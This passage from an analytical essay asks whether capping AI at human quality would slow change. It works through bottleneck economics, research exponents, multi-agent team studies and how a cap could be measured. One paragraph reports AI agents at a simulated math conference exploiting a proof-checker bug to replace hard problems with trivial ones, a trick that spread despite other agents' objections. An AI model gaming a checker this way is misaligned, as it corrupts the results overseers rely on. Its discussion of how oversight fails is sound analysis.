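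No research field has grown a millionfold, so any estimate of the exponent at that scale is an extrapolation. This is the strongest part of the defenders' argument, because they only need to show that the exponent is low, not that greater numbers are useless.

The exponent would have to be very low, though. If new ideas didn't get harder to find and experiments could keep up, 1,000 times the output would fit a century of research into about five weeks, and 32 times the output would fit it into a little over three years. The century of research would take about 25 years only if the exponent were near a tenth.

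The owner of the AI workers could also avoid much of the duplication by running fewer copies at a higher speed, which a quality cap allows. A researcher who thinks faster has no more reason to repeat earlier work than one who thinks better. Suppose the owner replaces a million copies at human pace with 10,000 copies at a hundred times human pace, the top of the range Amodei gives. If output grows with the square root of the number of copies, it rises from 1,000 times that of one person to 10,000 times (100 × 100). If it grows with the fourth root, it rises from 32 times to 1,000 times (10 × 100).

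Fast copies help most in subjects that need little besides thought and computers, such as mathematics. In biology, they would often have to wait for cells to grow. The headcount argument is therefore stronger where experiments are slow, but slow experiments would also hold back cleverer AI.

A stronger version of the argument is that some discoveries are beyond any number of capped AIs. A million independent attempts at a problem will almost certainly solve it if each has a one in 100,000 chance of success, but no number of attempts will solve it if the chance is zero. A million copies that think alike may also achieve little more than one copy would, because their attempts are not independent.

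There may well be such problems, and a cap would delay solving them for as long as it lasted. But people built the modern economy and its weapons without superhuman minds, so more discoveries of the same kind could make the first decade turbulent. The stronger version of the argument supports slower progress at the extreme, while the weaker one could also support a slower first decade, but only if the exponent is low and speed can't make up for it.

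### Familiar kinds of error

The proposers' clearest argument is that capped systems would be more predictable. Conjecture expects a bounded system, "when in doubt", to fail in the ways people fail instead of in completely unpredictable ways. A defender can extend this argument from single systems to institutions, which have long experience of what groups of people get wrong. Bank clerks sometimes steal, miscopy figures or help customers hide money, so banks have auditors and require two signatures on large payments. If AI clerks go wrong only in these ways, those controls have a chance of catching them. A much cleverer system might commit a kind of fraud that no auditor had imagined.

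Aguirre compares a person in control of a superintelligent system to a fern in charge of General Motors. He argues that even if the company's rules required it to do what the fern wanted, the two would be too different for the rule to mean anything. A cap would keep AI workers much more similar to the people who supervise them.

But another of his examples shows that the cap does not limit speed. He asks the reader to imagine being the chief executive of a large company where everyone else works a hundred times faster. The chief executive could lose track of what the employees are doing even if none of them were cleverer than a person.

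Misuse could also become much more common without taking new forms. Aguirre points out that a malicious person with enough money could already try to hire chemists to make a chemical weapon. This is hard, partly because the chemists have to agree to something plainly criminal. An obedient AI chemist of ordinary ability would remove that obstacle. The police would recognise the crime, but until now they have relied on most chemists refusing to take part.

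None of this makes progress slower, either at the extreme or in the first decade. Predictability might raise the pace of change that institutions can handle, so that a given amount of change does less harm. It could also speed up progress in the first decade, because employers, insurers and regulators would have fewer reasons to hold back. A hospital that refused to let an AI it didn't understand work with patients might accept a thousand AIs that made only the mistakes tired doctors make.

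## The case that bottlenecks set the pace with or without a cap

A hospital with unlimited free diagnoses from AI would still need nurses to draw blood, surgeons to operate and beds, and a shortage of any of these would limit how many patients it could treat. Many economists expect much the same of whole economies. They doubt that either the number or the quality of AI workers would set the pace of change for long, because output depends on the essential tasks that are hardest to speed up.

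The idea goes back to the economist William Baumol, who described a "cost disease" in 1967. When one industry becomes much more productive, its goods get cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) gives agriculture and manufacturing as examples. Industries that improve slowly, perhaps including many services, take up a growing share, so further progress in the fast industries adds less and less to overall growth. The paper suggests that AI could run into the same problem, with growth held down by whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

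### A ceiling on output

Economists usually describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose that people must do a fraction f of all tasks and AI can do the rest. If M is the amount of work done on the AI tasks and H the amount done on the human ones, each starting at 1, output is

Y = [(1 − f) · M^ρ + f · H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Plenty of one kind of work can make up for a lack of the other when σ is above 1, but not when σ is below 1. As σ approaches zero, the tasks are needed in fixed proportions, like the parts of a car.

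Take f = 0.1 and σ = 0.5. Then ρ is −1, and if people go on doing the same amount of work on their tenth of the tasks, the formula shrinks to

Y = 1 / (0.9/M + 0.1)

| Work on the AI tasks | Total output | Share of spending that goes to the human tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (today) | 1.0 | 10% |
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 18% |
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 53% |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 92% |
| Unlimited | 10 times | 100% |

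Unlimited AI labour therefore raises output at most tenfold. The last column shows Baumol's cost disease. The hundredfold gain that Erdil and Besiroglu calculated comes from the same formula, but they assumed that everyone would move into the remaining human tasks, which raises H to 10. If only some people can retrain, the maximum gain is between tenfold and a hundredfold.

In M, better AI workers have the same effect as more of them. Going from 100 times as much AI work to 1,000 times raises output only from 9.2 to 9.9 either way. If AI labour is already abundant, capping its quality at human level would therefore forgo a gain in output of about 8%. This is the best argument that a quality cap makes little difference to the pace of change.

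It assumes that quality has no effect on f, which is roughly right for a cap at expert level in each field. AI at that level could do any thinking that people are now paid for, so people would keep only the tasks that need a body and those that laws or customers reserve for them. Cleverer AI might shrink that group of tasks, but only indirectly, by inventing better robots. Under a cap at the level of the median person, people would also have to do the expert work. If that raised f from 10% to 30%, the ceiling would fall from tenfold to a little over threefold, so the cap itself would be a bottleneck.

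A ceiling on output is not a limit on speed, though. If output rose tenfold over ten years, annual growth would be

10^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 26%

That is close to explosive growth, and an economy that reached the ceiling in under nine years would pass the 30% threshold. If it took thirty years, growth would average 8%, still far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Anyone who expects bottlenecks to keep change manageable therefore has to show both that they exist and that the economy would approach its ceiling slowly.

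### How weak are the weak links?

The most thorough recent attempt to show this is *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), a preliminary paper by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti. They call the slow tasks "weak links" and set σ at 0.3, which would lower the ceiling in the example from tenfold to 2.7-fold.

They chose that value partly from studies of how easily machines replace labour. A review of many such studies supports an average of 0.3, while two recent papers find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits because the studies also capture firms handing whole tasks over to machines, which makes substitution look easier than it is between tasks.

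They also point to the share of American business income paid to computers, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. A computer chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should be spending a growing share of their money on it. Instead, computing became so cheap that its share shrank even as its use soared, as one would expect when σ is below 1.

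The height of the ceiling depends heavily on how far σ is below 1. Erdil and Besiroglu cite another review, which gives a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. In the example above, the bottom of that range puts the ceiling at about 6.6-fold and the top at about five million-fold. The second number is not a literal forecast, but the gap shows how little we can infer about the ceiling from knowing only that σ is below 1. All these estimates also come from economies in which the mix of machines and labour changed gradually, and nobody has measured σ in an economy with a practically unlimited supply of one input.

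Jones and Tonetti then ask how much past growth came from automation. They look at total factor productivity, the part of growth that additional workers and machines do not explain, in American private business between 1950 and 2023. They estimate that 87% of its growth would have disappeared if firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, even though the existing machines would have kept improving. Improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon runs into weak links, so most growth comes from extending machines to more tasks. To find out which tasks firms had automated and when, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a method of measurement they call "heroic".

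In the model's projections, growth speeds up for at least fifty years because automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry did, incomes become infinite around 2060, although, as in the models Davidson examined, this is not a literal forecast. The same weak links allow either result, depending on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks.

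Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes Jones's reliance on a century of data in which machines took over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, automating half of them takes about 34 years. The blog's author expects automation to come much sooner and growth to reach at least 30% a year, because general-purpose AI would leave fewer weak links.

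The historical rate does look like a poor guide to AI workers. Engineers had to design each earlier machine for its own task, whereas a system that can do any remote job could take over thousands of kinds of task at about the same time. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can still run away despite bottlenecks, provided that automation advances fast enough. But the historical rate may remain a fair guide to physical tasks for longer.

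Stagnant overall growth is also compatible with AI transforming broad sectors of the economy, as Coey (2025) points out in *Beware arguments from cost disease*. If software, legal advice and drug design became almost free while haircuts and childcare stayed as they are, national accounts might show modest growth even though lawyers had lost their jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu add that energy use, chip production and military strength could all grow explosively even if total output did not.

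Jones (2026), one of the economists most associated with weak links, argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward, because an attacker only has to break one link. A bad actor with an AI that excelled at software could do great harm by hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) concludes from the published version of the same essay that there are strong reasons to expect a modest effect on growth in the medium term. Both conclusions can be right, in which case a government might have twenty years to adjust its tax system but far less time to protect its banks.

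### Bodies, customers and habits

Physical work is the obvious candidate for a lasting bottleneck. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that machines have difficulty with walking, seeing and handling objects, which people do easily, but do well at tasks people find hard, such as arithmetic and chess.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this paradox to a growth model by the economist Pascual Restrepo. In Restrepo's model, AI can do any task given enough compute. As compute grows, AI takes over all the work that growth depends on, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Bara splits tasks into cognitive and physical ones and assumes that some essential physical tasks can't be automated with any amount of compute. Labour's share of income then settles permanently at a fixed level, which is half if physical work has a weight of one half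 in production.

This is weaker evidence about the pace of change than it seems, because Bara's main result uses a production function in which σ equals 1, so output has no ceiling. If physical work has a weight of one half and the number of workers is constant, output grows with the square root of compute. If compute doubled every year, the economy would grow by about 41% a year while people still did all the essential physical work. Physical bottlenecks protect wages in this model, but they prevent explosive growth only if compute grows more slowly or σ is below 1. Bara also assumes, rather than shows, that some physical tasks can never be automated.

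*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay by the economist Samuel Hammond for the Foundation for American Innovation, criticises the growth models in the reports by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu. Hammond considers both reports useful thought experiments with limited methods. He says that small changes in their assumptions determine whether growth explodes or fades. He expects the return on additional AI researchers to drift towards zero without a major breakthrough, instead of staying at the 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu take from Bloom. He also doubts that increasing returns in one firm add up to increasing returns for an economy. A pizzeria can keep reinvesting its profits in making pizza more efficiently, but its customers will eventually want hamburgers, which those improvements may not help it make.

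Hammond's argument about customers is harder to answer by adding AI workers, whatever their quality. Customers have only 24 hours in a day, a rich collector can drive only one of his cars at a time, and medicine can cure cancer only once. Hammond concludes that AI will bring a faster but temporary burst of growth, and he struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year.

The objection about customers applies to Erdil and Besiroglu's other main argument, but the objection about research does not, because their reinvestment model reaches 30% growth with no new technology. Hammond is less dismissive of rapid change than his title suggests. He thinks the burst could be "quite dramatic", and that present institutions would hardly survive even a fraction of the pace Erdil and Besiroglu have in mind. China grew by 10% a year for decades, but it was catching up with richer countries. Hammond illustrates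 the difference with a car, whose passengers can survive going from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds but not from 60 to 600. Although the burst would end, a government would still have to cope with its first decade.

Organisations' habits may hold AI back more than the technology does. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that inventing an AI method, turning it into products and getting people to use them are separate processes, and that the last is slow because organisations are slow to change. In their example, factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they had rearranged the whole factory around electricity, which took decades.

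The comparison fits AI tools better than AI workers. People have to work out new ways of working with a tool. An AI worker that could do everything a remote employee does could start in an existing job and follow its procedures, much as a new hire would. New firms could also staff themselves with AI from the start and have nothing to rearrange. But firms would still have to pay to check a human-quality AI worker's output, insure against its mistakes and connect it to old systems. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) gives these costs as reasons why AI replaces less work than it technically could. The paper assumes this gap in its model, so it is not evidence of how large the gap is.

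### Nine objections compared

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine reasons why AI that can replace human workers might not produce explosive growth, and roughly estimated how likely each was to be enough to block it.

| Objection | Chance of blocking explosive growth | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | 10–33% | Countries would have to act together for decades, against huge rewards for breaking ranks |
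| Land, energy or other inputs run short | 10–33% | The world could use roughly a hundred times more built-up land and a thousand times more energy |
| Automation comes slowly | 10–33% | Even the slowest plausible transition takes 30 to 40 years |
| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | 10–33% | People would have to keep a large part of all tasks |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Past figures for output have not usually been biased |
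| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% | Reinvestment could be enough without new ideas |
| People prefer to buy from people | 1–10% | The preference would have to cover an implausibly large part of the economy |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | 1–10% | None of them could replace human labour in general |
| Physical laws set limits | 1–10% | The economy is still very far from them |

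They call slow automation more compelling than most objections, though they don't rank the five in the upper band. Some tasks, especially general-purpose robotics, may need vastly more compute, data or research to automate than others. The effect of AI would then be spread out over time. If output rose ten-thousandfold over 80 years, growth would average only 12% a year.

They reply that the largest gap anyone has plausibly suggested between AI that first affects the economy and AI that can do everything is about a ten-billionfold increase in training compute, and that larger budgets, better chips and better software would close even that gap within 30 to 40 years. A ten-thousandfold rise over 35 years is 30% a year, so on these numbers their slowest case is almost exactly at the threshold.

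Most of the growth would also come late. In the example with σ at 0.5, reducing the human share of tasks from 50% to 40% raises the ceiling from 2 to 2.5 times today's output, while reducing it from 20% to 10% raises the ceiling from 5 to 10 times. Even if automation proceeds at a steady rate, growth is slow at first and very fast near the end. In Jones and Tonetti's model, too, incomes explode only once the last weak links have gone. Decades of modest growth would therefore not show that the danger had passed.

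Erdil and Besiroglu use history to estimate the chance that scarce inputs will become a bottleneck. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and one serious bottleneck appeared in that time, when population stopped keeping pace with output. From this, they use a simple statistical rule to estimate a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up another tenfold. They then lower that figure because land and energy leave room for output to grow a hundredfold. At 30% growth a year, the economy would use up that room in less than eighteen years, so this kind of bottleneck would slow growth in the second decade rather than the first. The time it takes to build factories could slow growth earlier.

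Regulation is the only one of the nine that anyone could choose to impose. They expect it to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. People smuggled out both, and Britain eventually repealed the bans.

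Erdil and Besiroglu warn against combining the chances in the table as if the objections were independent, because several depend on the same unknowns. If σ is very low, unreliable AI and a preference for human services both become serious obstacles. If many AI workers thinking in parallel are good at solving problems in general, they will probably find ways around several bottlenecks at once. Five independent objections with a 20% chance each would leave only about a one-in-three chance of getting past them all. Because the objections are linked, Erdil and Besiroglu can take all nine seriously and still put the odds of explosive growth at about even. A good measurement of σ would therefore change those odds a lot.

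### Who pays for the next AI worker

The numbers view assumes that income from AI workers pays for more of them. But while most income still goes to people, some of the money for new data centres and robots has to come from people's savings. If AI cuts wages, it also cuts those savings. Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* when automation could continue without people's savings.

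Their condition is that the savings out of income from capital and AI labour must cover the investment needed to maintain the existing machines and go on automating. In symbols, with S for the share of each kind of income that its owners save,

S(capital) × income from capital + S(AI) × income from AI labour ≥ required investment

Edhan and Hellman use "automation breakaway" for the point at which owners' savings alone can fund further automation. Suppose an economy has an output of 100, of which capital earns 30, AI labour 10 and people 60. Owners receive the income from capital and AI labour and save 40% of it, or 16. Workers save 10% of their income, or 6. If automation needs an investment of 20 a year, 4 of that must come from workers' savings. If AI labour later earns 30 and people 40, owners save 24 and no longer need the workers' money, unless the required investment has risen above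 24. Edhan and Hellman treat that condition separately, because breakaway lasts only if owners' savings keep up with the growing cost of further automation.

Automating too fast before breakaway can undermine further automation, because it removes wages that were helping to pay for it. Further automation can also make breakaway more secure, even if it lowers total output. If output in the example fell to 98 but owners received 66 of it, they would save 26.4, more than before.

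The paper is theoretical and does not estimate when any real economy would reach breakaway. A shortage of savings also looks easier to overcome than the other bottlenecks, since it eases as AI labour earns more. A quality cap affects the shortage only indirectly. Edhan and Hellman measure AI labour as a single quantity that combines the number of systems with their quality, so cheaper copies could make up for a limit on quality. But a cap would delay breakaway if better AI would have earned more per dollar spent on it.

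### What evidence from today's AI can show

Forecasts that start from current AI are mostly modest. Jones and Tonetti report that Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and arrived at 0.7 points. The larger figure would be a substantial gain for a rich country, where productivity often grows by only about 1% a year, but it is far from explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* explains that the low forecasts are based on the view that firms can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks. The evidence on cost savings comes mostly from tasks that are relatively easy for AI, so it may overstate AI's benefits.

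These forecasts provide little information about AI that could replace a whole worker. Suppose a programmer spends half the week writing code and the other half finding out what customers want, reviewing the code and fixing what breaks. A tool that writes code ten times faster makes the programmer about 1.8 times as productive, and one that writes it instantly only doubles output, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. An AI worker of human quality would also do the rest of the work, although its employer might still want a person to review the code. Replacing the programmer could therefore matter more than all the improvements to the tool combined.

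Both sides should therefore expect small gains from AI tools. People who think bottlenecks are permanent expect gains to stay small, while people who think large numbers of human-level AIs could overcome them expect large gains once AI can do entire jobs. Small gains from tools don't settle the dispute, though large ones would count against strong bottlenecks.

Data on current use can show how long firms take to change their procedures, how much they spend on checking AI's work, and whether customers and insurers accept the results. Some of these delays would remain if AI systems served as workers rather than tools. If established firms needed ten years to reorganise around AI that cost them a few dollars an hour, it would be odd to expect AI workers to spread through the same firms in two years, unless new competitors with almost no human staff took their customers first.

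## Whether many human-level systems add up to more than human quality

No single engineer could design an airliner, yet companies of engineers, each within the ordinary human range of ability, do it regularly. If AI systems can combine in the same way, capping the quality of each one would not cap what a large group of them can achieve.

### Speed, numbers and quality as forms of superintelligence

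The online reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises three forms of superintelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it improves by gaining members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all, even if it is no faster than they are.

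A quality cap rules out only quality superintelligence, so a capped system could still think much faster than a person. At 100 times human speed, a year of thought takes 3.65 days, so a system whose ideas are no better than a good student's could do the thinking for a four-year doctorate in about two weeks.

It is less clear whether a group of capped systems could become a collective superintelligence, because the standard is high. *Collective superintelligence*, an entry by Leo and Pablo in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, defines it as a group that vastly outperforms any existing "cognitive system" across many very general domains. By that definition, ten thousand AI accountants that did the work of ten thousand human accountants would not qualify.

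### Google DeepMind on groups of human-level systems

In the Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss how AI might go beyond the human level. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) for a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. ASI (artificial superintelligence) has to outperform large groups of human experts at virtually everything. As a concrete test, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on one problem with 2010 technology. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

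That leaves a wide gap between the two. They accept that a system that matched experts in a broad range of fields, but never surpassed them, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. Under a cap at expert level, even a single copy could therefore be well beyond their AGI.

They list six advantages of digital minds that grow with more compute. AI can take in and put out information faster than people, think faster, hold far more in working memory and move from one computer to another. Its owner can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned on the job. Copies can also share what they learn, sometimes by directly exchanging updates to their neural networks. If a human tax adviser leaves after a year on a client's affairs, the replacement needs months to catch up. The owner of an AI adviser with the same experience could make fifty copies that all remember that year's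 work.

Memory is a borderline case among these advantages. A lawyer who could keep all 100,000 pages of a case in mind would be a better lawyer, so a strict cap on quality might have to limit memory.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that human-level systems could use these advantages to form automated companies, trade with one another in markets or work under a central planner. Human companies need layers of managers partly because no chief executive can talk to 50,000 employees, but an AI chief executive might be able to. They find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would not amount to superintelligence. They think the main question is how many kinds of problem such groups could handle. But their example relies on speed as well as numbers, so it doesn't show that numbers alone would be enough.

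They also name seven things that could slow progress from AGI to ASI. Several, such as a shortage of training data or the limits of today's neural networks, mainly make it harder to build better individual systems, which a quality cap would forbid anyway. Others would also affect groups of systems. These include the cost of compute, deliberate regulation and what they call the evaluation problem, a large group's need for a reliable way to tell good work from bad.

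Sharing what one copy of an AI learns is an advantage only if what it learned is right. In one case study, AI agents proved mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread to others. Some agents objected and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop it.

Another friction is the "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that AI trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot form new ones. They argue that a model trained only on science from before Newton would probably never reason its way to general relativity. They think groups of AI systems might become superhuman despite this barrier. That is plausible for problems that existing concepts can solve, but if no copy can form a new concept, it is hard to see how adding copies would produce one.

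They think human groups owe their intelligence mainly to working in parallel and to the diversity that comes from specialisation. They consider it an open question whether copies of one model, which often differ only in their instructions, can be diverse enough, though copies can obviously work in parallel.

### What happens when researchers add agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single AI agents with teams of up to four. The study covers 260 combinations of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six sets of tasks, and four ways of organising a team. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent it was compared with.

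| Task | Single agent's score | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The last two columns give the change relative to the single agent. The change averaged −0.3% over all tasks and kinds of team, but individual results varied enormously. Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can read the regulatory news while another goes through a company's filings. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. The team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the materials, which wasted effort because the agent that made the object could see both itself.

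Kim and colleagues also estimate that adding agents tends to worsen results once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is a rough guide at best, because their statistical model explains well under half of the variation in results and the office tasks are an exception.

Because the four agents in this experiment shared one agent's budget, the result shows whether organisation is worth the share of the budget it uses. It doesn't show what happens when an owner adds a million AI workers, which adds their compute as well. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) has the same limit. It compared single agents with teams given an equal amount of thinking, on questions that require linking several facts, and found that single agents did as well or better. But the paper's theory predicts that teams become competitive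 when they get more compute, or when a single agent makes poor use of the material it is given.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) increased total compute with the number of agents in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They ran up to 100 copies of a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, for 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips or finding ways to attack a web browser. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted.

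Copies that worked alone soon stopped adding much. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N independent attempts is expected to be about

μ + σ · √(2 ln N)

The square root is about 3.0 for a hundred attempts and 5.3 for a million, so ten thousand times as many agents would not double the gain over an average attempt.

Working together helped because it raised the average score. On a task of classifying the points in a network, a team of ten with a shared message board scored 79 on average, while the best of ten separate agents scored 69. But on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried a team of 100, it scored lower than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 on all four tasks, and beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks.

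In the formula, adding teams improves the answer as slowly as adding agents does, which gives some support to the view that a quality cap slows change. But the formula describes many attempts at one hard problem. This limit does not apply when a million agents work on a million separate problems, so extra copies can quickly answer many questions at the level they have already reached.

Teams of the small model could also make up for some of its lower quality. For the same money, they beat agents running GPT-5.6-sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, on four of eight tasks. If organised copies of a weaker system can match a stronger one half the time, a cap on single systems will sometimes let through abilities it was meant to exclude. However, this evidence covers only tasks with an automatic scorer. Code, formal proofs and cyberattacks often have something like one, but a theory of inflation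 or a plan for a military campaign does not.

Teams may also improve with training. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model to work as a small company, with a chief executive that could hire up to eight specialists. The company scored 39.0% on a set of difficult mathematical proofs, against 23.8% for a single agent, but it did no better on coding. A single agent allowed to think long enough to produce as much text as the whole company achieved about four-fifths of the company's average gain across the tests. The company's clearer advantage was that it got similar results in about a third of the time. Two other models did worse as companies than as single agents on 12 of 16 tests each. Experiments on untrained teams may therefore underestimate what copies could do once developers train them to work together.

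Coordination also takes effort. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, in web-development tasks, the amount of text each agent had to process was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger groups. Human companies have the same problem and cope by splitting into departments, so coordination limits the size of a team more than the size of a workforce.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

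A hospital might ask a hundred AI doctors to vote on a diagnosis. If each is wrong a fifth of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will almost never be wrong, but if they all make the same mistakes, the vote will be no more accurate than a single doctor's diagnosis.

Statisticians measure this with the correlation between errors, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. When N estimates are averaged, they carry as much information as

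N / (1 + (N − 1) · ρ)

independent ones, a formula that *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces to the statistician Leslie Kish. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model. Put into the formula, that makes a million copies worth 1.25 independent advisers. For different models of similar quality the correlation was 0.42, which would make any number of them worth at most 2.4. The formula is only a rough guide to votes on right and wrong answers, but it shows how little a bigger committee adds.

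Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits the gain from combining them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that in one dataset, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and more accurate models had more errors in common. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that combining three models raised accuracy by about one percentage point, compared with about nine if their errors had been unrelated.

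Human experts also share errors, because they have read the same textbooks, so groups of AIs are at a disadvantage only to the extent that their errors are more alike than those of human experts. Shared errors also matter less when a group divides up the work. Engineers building an airliner each do a part instead of voting on the whole design, and tests catch many of the mistakes. Shared errors are therefore a good reason to doubt that many identical copies would have much better judgement than one, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could build something no single copy could.

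### Above the ceiling in some fields and below it in others

The largest group effort so far is hard to interpret. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. According to OpenAI, the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that they exchanged 2.7 million messages, about 270 each. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 hours, which would take one person 440 years of full-time work.

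Nobody outside OpenAI had verified the proof at the time, although another AI model had translated it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The agents also ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", its flagship, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). This makes it hard to separate the effect of using many agents from the effect of using a better model. If the proof stands, the agents did what no mathematician had managed, but we don't know whether a hundred of them, or 10,000 copies of a weaker model, could have done the same.

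Other AI systems of 2026 did much less well on long tasks. Wang and colleagues asked agents to formalise the proof of Carleson's theorem so that a computer could check it. The best of five GPT-5.6-sol agents scored about 48 out of 100. In the network task, the small Qwen model averaged 52.0 points after six hours and only 52.7 after twelve. Genewein and colleagues also list learning on the job, handling very long material and robust planning as weaknesses of today's models.

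Whether a system with uneven abilities exceeds a human ceiling depends on how the cap is defined. A cap on average ability would allow a system that outdid every living mathematician if it was bad enough at other things, such as planning, to bring its average down, while a cap on each field would forbid that system even if it could not yet do an ordinary office job. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already. If they are right, a strict cap in every field would rule out the first AI able to replace a typical worker, unless its developers deliberately made it worse at the tasks where it exceeded humans. That would slow change much more than a cap on average ability, but it would also be harder to persuade developers to accept.

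Speed also makes it harder to judge whether many human-level systems together exceed human quality. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-driven project that translated 500,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in under two weeks. No programmer could do that alone in that time, but none of the lines needs to be better than what a competent programmer would have written.

### What a cap would have to measure

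Wang and colleagues' results on Carleson's theorem show that a regulator's assessment of a model depends heavily on what the regulator tests. All the scores below come from the same small model.

| How the model was used | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One agent, on average | 3.5 |
| Best of 100 separate agents | 19.0 |
| One team of ten, on average | 23.2 |
| Best of ten teams of ten | 54.8 |

The simplest way to enforce a quality cap is to test single copies, which is roughly what "no better than a person" suggests. A regulator who did this would record 3.5, while a customer with enough money to run many copies would get 54.8. The test would therefore miss most of what this model can do with many copies and a good scorer.

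A cap on teams would have to specify how many agents a team has, how they are organised and how much compute they use. The owner could change any of these after the test, or train the copies to cooperate better, as Zarov and colleagues did. Comparing the team with one person would set too low a standard, because ordinary human companies already exceed it. Comparing it with an equal number of people would be fairer, but it would be impractical to hire 10,000 mathematicians to test 10,000 agents. For large groups, a regulator would in practice have to limit the number of agents or their compute, which makes the policy a scale cap.

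Speed matters for teams as it does for single systems. Zarov and colleagues' company would score about the same as their single agent with extra thinking time on a test that ignored speed, but a trading firm or an air-defence unit would much prefer the one that finished in a third of the time.

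## Whether capped AI can make itself cheaper and more numerous

A quality cap limits what an AI system can do, but not what it costs to run. It would allow a new system that does equally good work with a tenth of the chips, so the same hardware could run ten times as many copies. The cap forbids AI systems that do AI research from designing cleverer successors, but allows them to find ways to do the same work with less hardware. Either kind of research could become a feedback loop, because cleverer AI may be better at designing AI, and cheaper AI lets its owner run more AI researchers.

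Research on making AI smarter overlaps with research on making it cheaper, because a better training method lets a developer build either a smarter model for the same money or an equally smart one for less. Developers now use much of the gain to make models smarter. Under a cap they could use it only to cut costs, so the number of AI workers might grow faster than it would without the cap.

### From falling costs to a larger workforce

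Engineers have several ways to make a model cheaper without making it better. A smaller network that has trained for longer can often match a larger one, and halving a network's size roughly halves the cost of each answer. New generations of chips also do more operations per dollar.

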